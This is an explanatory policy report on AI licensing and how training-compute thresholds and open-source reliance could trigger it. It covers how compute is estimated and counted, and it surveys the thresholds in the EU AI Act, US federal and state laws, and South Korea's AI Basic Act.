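# Training compute and open-source reliance as triggers for AI licensing

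## What an AI license is and what can trigger it

An AI license is government permission that a developer must have before training, releasing or operating an AI model. Governments already license many dangerous activities, including air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Since 2023, legislators, company executives and researchers have proposed licensing the most capable AI models. Students and small firms train harmless models every day, and hardly anyone wants officials to approve those. A licensing law therefore needs a trigger, a criterion that determines which models need a license.

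Two possible triggers for an AI license are training compute and openness. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Openness is less precisely defined. It can mean that the developer publishes its model for anyone to download, or that it built the model from components other people published. Legislators have already written compute thresholds into law, but nearly all of these thresholds require developers to report or take safety measures, not to wait for permission.

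### Licenses, registration and reporting

To tell a license from the duties that resemble it, ask what the developer may not do until the state acts.

| Duty | What the developer does | What it must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes information about its model or its safety practices | Nothing |
| Notification | Tells an agency that it is training, or has trained, a covered model | Nothing |
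| Registration | Enters itself or its model on an official list | At most the entry itself |
| Mandatory audit | Lets an outside examiner check it against a standard | At most the examiner's report |
| License | Applies, and shows that it meets set conditions | The agency's decision |

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois belong near the top of that table. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that breaks such a law faces a penalty afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats this timing as the main difference between mandates enforced by supervisors and licenses, which are meant to prevent breaches.

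A power to block a release falls just short of a license. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government such a power. Under a blocking power, the developer may release a model unless an official intervenes, whereas a license requires an official's approval first. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because a model that nobody has had time to examine can be released under a blocking power but not under a license.

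Some bills could be read as creating either a license or a reporting duty. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to the advocacy group ARI, it would require developers of advanced AI to give information to the Department of Energy and bar them from releasing new models until they complied. This is a license if the department must find the submission satisfactory before release, but a reporting duty with a harsh penalty for noncompliance if a complete submission is enough.

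A scheme's name does not reliably show whether it works as a license. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register", but they must also undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues count it among the schemes that require approval. A voluntary scheme also does not always feel voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) applies the word "licensing" to a federal review process that no statute calls a license.

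### Before training, before release, in operation

The most familiar kind of AI license is a license to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to drug approval, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. The developer would have to show that the finished model meets a set of safety standards, and would keep the license only as long as the model continued to meet them.

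Requiring a license only at release may be too late, because someone can steal or leak a model before then. Companies also use new models internally and try them on paid testers well before launch, and they may never sell some models because they want them for producing other things. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider adding a license to train. Its conditions might include enough security to protect the model from theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Licenses at this earlier stage have fewer precedents, but one is the special certificate that the builder of an experimental aircraft needs before test flights in the United States.

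Once a model is in use, a license matters because the agency can revoke it. European financial supervisors can revoke a bank's authorization, and a company that runs an AI model on its own servers could likewise have to switch it off. Revocation achieves much less once outsiders have copies of the model, so if anyone can download a model, the decision before release is close to the last one a regulator can make about it. Anderljung and colleagues note that a developer may be able to change how it offers a model only if the model has not yet spread, and they advise against open release until the model appears sufficiently safe.

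An agency can also license the company instead of a model or training run. The developer then doesn't have to apply again for every new version, but the agency examines each version less closely.

### What developers make and what they release

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through a model and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Most of the training usually happens in one long run on broad data, called pre-training, which produces a foundation model that people can adapt to many tasks.

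Developers usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American proposals, would take ten thousand of these chips about a year.

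Fine-tuning is further training that changes or specializes an existing model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that it usually took around 1 percent of the pre-training compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14 percent. Anyone with a model's weights and some hardware can fine-tune it. Inference is the computation that happens when people use the finished model, and it does not count as training compute.

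Models can be open to different degrees. A developer may keep the weights on its own machines and let customers use the model only through a chat page or a programming interface. It may publish the weights but not the training data and code, which makes the model open-weight. Or it may publish the weights, data and code, and let everyone use, study, modify and share them. People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as "open-source", and Anderljung and colleagues use the term for any model made freely available online. Developers attach private release terms to what they publish, such as Apache 2.0 or Meta's terms for its Llama models. Programmers also call these terms licenses, but no government grants them.

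### What makes a good trigger

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that any law would need a section defining what it regulates, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Legislators care about danger, but nobody can measure a model's danger directly, least of all before the model exists, so they need a proxy for it.

Heim and Koessler list the features that make training compute a useful one, and the list serves for judging any trigger.

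- It tracks risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm.
- Developers know it early. They plan large runs with care and can estimate the compute before training starts.
- It is cheap to measure. One number follows from the design of the model and the amount of data, whereas data quality has many dimensions and capability tests go out of date.
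- It is hard to manipulate. A developer might lower its score on a particular test without weakening the model much, but with given methods, cutting compute costs it real capability.
- It spares small actors. By Heim and Koessler's estimate the computing for a final run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments.

They add that outsiders can check training compute, since a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. But compute is only a loose guide to risk. More compute tends to lower prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is tight. Direct estimates of risk would be a better guide but are far harder to produce.

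Any workable trigger will be both over-inclusive, covering some models that pose little risk, and under-inclusive, missing some that pose a lot. Lowering a compute threshold increases the first error, and raising it increases the second. Anderljung and colleagues point out that models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time, because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. A compute threshold also misses some dangerous systems entirely. For example, researchers used a narrow drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates. Anderljung and colleagues, who cite this case, exclude such narrow models from their definition of frontier AI and suggest more targeted laws for them.

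The burden of a rule triggered unnecessarily depends on what the rule requires. A needless reporting duty creates some paperwork, but a needless license requirement can delay a project for months. Heim and Koessler accordingly argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Their argument counts against licensing based on compute alone. A legislature could instead require developers to apply for a license if their model exceeds a compute threshold, then grant or refuse it based on tests of the model. Heim and Koessler similarly treat compute as an initial filter before closer scrutiny, although they had mainly notification and evaluation duties in mind. Developers of harmless models above the threshold would still have to wait for a decision.

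Openness only partly meets the same standards. Anyone can easily check whether a developer has published its weights, but only after publication, and the developer can change its mind before then. That makes published weights an awkward trigger for a license to train. A developer knows before training whether it will start from someone else's model, though outsiders may struggle to confirm this.

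### Two meanings of the open-source criterion

A rule that mentions open source may concern whether the developer publishes its own model (release) or whether it built that model from weights, code or data that someone else had published (open-source reliance). A company that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on medical records and sells access through a website relies on open source but releases nothing. A laboratory that trains a model from scratch and then posts the weights does the reverse. If a clause exempts "open-source AI" without defining it, neither developer can tell whether it is exempt.

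People have disagreed about whether licensing rules should be looser or stricter for openly released models. Altman told Ossoff that licensing should not stop open-source models, individual researchers or start-ups. He associated openness with small scale and saw it as a reason for leniency. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told the Senate the same year that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. He saw open release as the way a dangerous model would reach the country's competitors.

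Using a model's origin as a trigger requires deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties but no license, used compute to make this distinction. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a distinct covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original. The governor vetoed the bill.

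Anderljung and colleagues describe a loophole that involves both meanings. A developer trains a model to just under the threshold and publishes it, then someone else trains it further, so the total compute exceeds the threshold although neither of them exceeded it alone. They suggest minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. This would partly close the loophole, but it would also impose duties on open developers that closed developers of the same size would not have.

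### The proposals of 2023

Most later arguments about AI licensing go back to the May 16, 2023 Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Ossoff asked his question. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, preferred a model based on the Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would have to make the case that benefits outweigh harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and when Graham pressed her on licenses, she conceded only that some tools might need one.

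Altman described two possible triggers in his answer to Ossoff. He said a compute threshold would be "the easiest" and would have to move up or down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold, which is harder to apply but in his view more accurate, and gave the examples of a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was not proposing licenses for the models that existed then.

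*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with authors from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It was the most careful early treatment of the idea. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing alongside self-regulation and after-the-fact penalties, and thought it warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold but did not recommend it. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses, that industry could capture a regulator dependent on its expertise, and that governments could abuse the power to withhold permission.

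In September, Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would have companies "register with an independent oversight body" and refers to licenses conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, which makes this a license in substance, though the text does not say whether a company would need one before training or only before release. The trigger is even vaguer. According to the full text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), the framework covers "sophisticated general-purpose" models and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but includes no compute figure and no rule on open source. Its example of a sophisticated model is GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time and so the kind of system Altman had said licensing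 was not for. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed that licensing firms properly would first require defining its key elements.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which treats licensing as a form of "approval regulation", found that no one had yet set out a full licensing scheme and assessed whether it would work. By then, political support for licensing was weakening. Sam Altman told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In June 2026 he urged Congress to pay for testing and to reject any mandatory approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

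In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their own bill, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, that developers would then need government permission to work on "advanced" AI. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what "advanced" means and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

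## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used for training. Both calculations are easy, and their results are usually fairly close. Deciding what to count is harder, because developers now use compute for many things besides the long pre-training run, and experts disagree about which of them a threshold should cover.

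### From the model and its data

A developer splits its training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameter method needs N, the number of parameters used to process each token, and D, the number of tokens the model trains on.

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

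Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which triggers notification and safety duties but no license. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. This omission rarely makes much difference. Although Llama's training included some passages of 131,000 tokens, a detailed count that Erben and colleagues cite came to 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 percent more than the formula gives.

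A bigger mistake is possible with a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only part of its network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that this design raises the question of which compute should count. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

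6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and place the model well above the EU threshold instead of well below it. Erben and colleagues use only active parameters. The European Commission (2025) defines N as the total number of parameters in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, but offers that formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For other models, it tells developers to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only the active parameters.

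The Commission's worked examples also show that neither size nor data alone is enough to determine a model's training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another, with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### From the chips

The hardware method starts from the machines.

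Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform in theory, and utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and the figure of 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week is for a chip running at that speed throughout. Real training runs are slower because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization for language models between 20 and 60 percent.

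At 40 percent utilization, an A100 performs about 7.5 × 10^19 operations a week. A run of 10^26 operations would then need 1.3 million chip-weeks, or 100,000 chips for about 13 weeks. Ten thousand chips would need two and a half years, compared with about a year at full speed. Nvidia's successor to the A100, the H100, is about three times as fast, and xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis by July 2024. At 40 percent utilization, that cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

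The same arithmetic can reveal a bad estimate. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent utilization, they would take nearly ten weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last. If the answer had been three days or three years, one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Moving to 8-bit numbers can therefore halve the training time without lowering the count.

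Compute is harder to count for very low-precision models such as BitNet, which replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the parameter formula might fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet models, but they derive that figure from the energy the operations consume, not from how many there are. It therefore fits poorly with a rule that counts all operations alike, and a developer that used it would cut its reported total by a factor of almost 40.

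The hardware method is convenient because it covers everything the chips did, including complicated procedures that have no simple formula. For the same reason, it can't separate activities that ran on the same chips. It also leaves out work done on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to generate training data with a closed model. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage of training, but this requires knowing the model's design and the amount of data, which many companies keep secret.

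### How close the two estimates come

The two methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published information to use both. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and compare their geometric mean with the threshold. An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by only about 1 percent. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to look more closely at how the developer counted.

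The Commission lets developers use either method, or another they choose, if in their best judgment the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must also document their assumptions. A developer could thus report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

Heim and Koessler didn't think such details were critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. That seems right for a rule meant to identify the biggest models and have their developers notify an agency. It seems less suitable for a license, because two companies could train almost identical models, estimate their own training compute at 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and only one would have to wait for permission. Checking those estimates independently is a separate problem.

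### Pre-training alone, or everything

After pre-training, a developer usually fine-tunes its model on examples of good answers. It may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The developer may also use a model to write new training material, known as synthetic data. It will also have run experiments along the way and discarded many of them.

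In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. The scaling research that links compute to performance measured pre-training compute, so they saw no empirical basis for a threshold that included anything else. Fine-tuning also added too little compute to matter. And because many people fine-tune the same model many times, often outside the company that made it, a rule that counted cumulative compute could require endless recounting.

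They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they wanted regulators to capture these gains by testing the improved model rather than by adding later training to the compute count.

The EU AI Act counts training compute cumulatively. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, alongside pre-training. A recital helps interpret a law and creates no duty by itself, but the article that sets the threshold also refers to a "cumulative amount of computation".

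Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument that training after pre-training uses too little compute to count. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that fine-tuning Llama on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, as Heim and Koessler would have expected. But for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, Erben and colleagues report that about 20 percent of the compute budget went to training after pre-training. They add that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

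That 20 percent is the best public figure for 2025, but it may be a poor guide to the models of 2026. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek had published details of how it divided its compute, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of reasoning models had not. DeepSeek's R1 was also an early reasoning model.

Later training can decide whether a threshold applies even if it makes up only 20 percent of total compute. With that share, a model whose pre-training takes between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 on Heim and Koessler's count and above it on a cumulative one. If later training grew to half the total, the range would start at 5 × 10^24.

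The worry about endless recounting is also weaker when the original developer does the reinforcement learning itself, because the company plans and pays for that work and knows which chips it used. Recounting remains a real problem when thousands of outsiders fine-tune a published model. The Commission has a separate rule for those cases. According to its *General FAQ*, outsiders take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

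Heim co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its four authors note that none of them necessarily endorses every claim in it.

### The Commission's rules and an alternative

The European Commission uses two counts. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, developers count only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether it passes 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to pose "systemic risk", they use a cumulative count, which generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

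Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's current state. The two approaches give the same result for most items.

| Computation | European Commission, cumulative count | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
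| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if other models could use the data |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | No |
| Failed experiments | No | No |
| Testing the finished model | No | No |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No | No |
| Training several models and combining their weights | Yes, for all of them | Depends on how the developer combines them |

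The Commission excludes failed experiments, even those that used a lot of compute, when they improve the model only through what people learned from them. Erben and colleagues similarly compare abandoned branches to earlier research that every developer builds on. By the same reasoning, compute used before a crash should still count if the run resumes from saved weights, because the final model builds on those weights. The total therefore measures the compute that went into one model, which can be far less than the whole project used.

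In reinforcement learning, most of the computation may go into producing attempts rather than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go entirely through games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 500 times the 10^11 or so needed to train on it. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the system that was playing them.

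Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text that any model could learn from. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and trains a new model with 40 billion parameters on those. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 operations in all. Training the new model takes 2.4 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues would count only the training, while the Commission would also count the generation, including the 4 trillion discarded tokens, and reach a total almost 18 times as high.

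Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's version is closer to Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation. But they object that a company shouldn't get a higher count for making data in-house than for buying the same data elsewhere. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which texts in a dataset came from a model, or from which one. The Commission makes an exception for public synthetic data on similar grounds, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this exception also covers data that the developer publishes itself, so a developer could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

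Combining models produces another large gap between the counts. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26, because it includes the compute behind all the combined weights. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25, because they argue that joining models mostly reuses abilities they already had. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, and suggest revisiting it if anyone does. When a developer merges the weights of models with a common base into a single set, they would count the base once and add the separate training of each model.

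To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total. They chose this figure because it is roughly the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. Many techniques fall far below it. One round of preference training for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. But DeepSeek-R1's later training, which gave the model much of its ability to reason, was right at the limit, at about 20 percent. Slightly less training of the same kind could have been exempt from detailed tracking, although Erben and colleagues would let the regulator demand a count for any technique that worried it.

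### When counting starts and stops

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they have to keep monitoring the total. Later training by the same developer counts toward that total, even after release, so a model that was below the threshold at launch can cross it through updates.

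The total excludes inference for customers, though the operations a model uses to write text may count if the developer uses that text as private training data. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU threshold, the American reporting order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attached any obligation to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes many attempts at each question or reasons for longer. Under any of these counting rules, the second model's total would be a hundred times smaller, even though it had the same capability.

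## Compute thresholds in laws, bills and treaty proposals

No legislature has yet passed a licensing scheme with a compute threshold, though senators and advocates have drafted some. The table shows the main thresholds as of December 2026, including the one in the most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status | What crossing it does |
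|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, with notification and safety duties |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | In use | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, with documentation duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 | Required reports to the Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Requires disclosure and incident reports, plus a safety framework from large companies |
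| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Enacted July 2026 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of large companies |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 in the draft decree | In force | Requires risk management |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Pending in the House | Would require disclosure, with audits and outside assessment for bigger companies |
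| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Would bar release by developers outside a federal testing program |
| Center for AI Policy model bill | 10^24 and 10^26 | Proposal, 2024 | Would require registration at the lower figure and a permit at the higher |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 | Proposal, 2025 | Would require monitoring at the lower figure and prohibit training at the higher |

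### The European presumption

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it links to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission disagrees, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation without reopening the act.

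A developer whose model has this status must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intrusion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the act describes these duties only broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. The Commission can fine a developer or have it withdraw a model from the market, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to train or release the model.

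The lower figure, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the act. A model above it counts as general-purpose only if it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its training used ten times as much compute. General-purpose models carry lighter duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy, and some open-source models are exempt from part of these. Light duties suit such a low threshold because, at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many small companies can afford.

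### How 10^26 spread through American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections for the weights, and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than language models, and the order's drafters worried that such a model could help someone design a pathogen.

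The order also applied to computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of that speed could in theory perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. xAI's Memphis cluster had about that speed in 2024. These were all reporting duties, and the order gave the department no power to refuse a training run. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

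According to CSIS, the 10^26 threshold remains the reference point for most state bills, even though the order is no longer in force. California's SB 1047 added a cost test, so training a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Critics objected to this trigger as well as to the bill's duties. They worried that the threshold might in time capture routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the bill in 2024, writing that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

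The next year, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but relaxed the duties. It also replaced the test of the model's cost with one of the company's size. According to the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

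Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those that pass the revenue test, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up with no revenue still has the reporting duties once it starts a large enough training run, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue test.

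SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training text could therefore have a much higher total under the EU rules than under SB 53. The EU threshold is also a tenth of SB 53's.

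The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, if their computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the second category because of DeepSeek-R1, which showed in January 2025 how capable a relatively cheap model could be. But developers might produce an equally capable small model with another technique, and the clause would not cover it.

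Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the clause on distillation and adopted California's revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

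Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, which neither of the other states requires.

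The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, contains a registration requirement worded like a licensing law. Under the clause, from 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. Licensing statutes often begin with a similar general prohibition and an exception for license holders. Here the developer only has to file information and pay the fee; it does not have to convince the agency first that its model is safe.

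A compute threshold can also work in a developer's favor. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would limit the liability of developers of frontier models, which it defines as models that take more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and met the bill's other conditions. A company whose model fell just below both thresholds would not get this protection, so it would have a reason to want its compute count to be higher.

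Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill with the same compute and revenue tests, while a Michigan bill uses only spending thresholds. It would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year.

South Korea also has a training compute threshold in national law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the figure to a presidential decree, and the science ministry's draft decree set it at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above the threshold don't need a permit, but they must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for safety incidents.

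### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. They had released a discussion draft the month before as part of the broader Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The bill copies SB 53's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold and the rule that later training counts toward it. It divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending, including that of affiliates, over the previous 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

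| Tier | Test beyond 10^26 operations | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

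The spending test covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. It reaches some companies that the state laws put in their lower tier. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and several billion dollars from investors isn't a "large" developer in California, but it would be one under the federal bill. A laboratory with no sales would still be in the lowest federal tier, however much it spent, because both conditions must hold.

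The license in the FRONTIER Act is for the companies that check models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these "independent verification organizations" after finding that each was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if, for example, new technology made the organization's methods obsolete.

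These organizations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The developer could release the model without waiting for a favorable opinion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but only after making a finding to justify it. A preliminary finding would allow a suspension of up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, and renewal would require a fresh finding.

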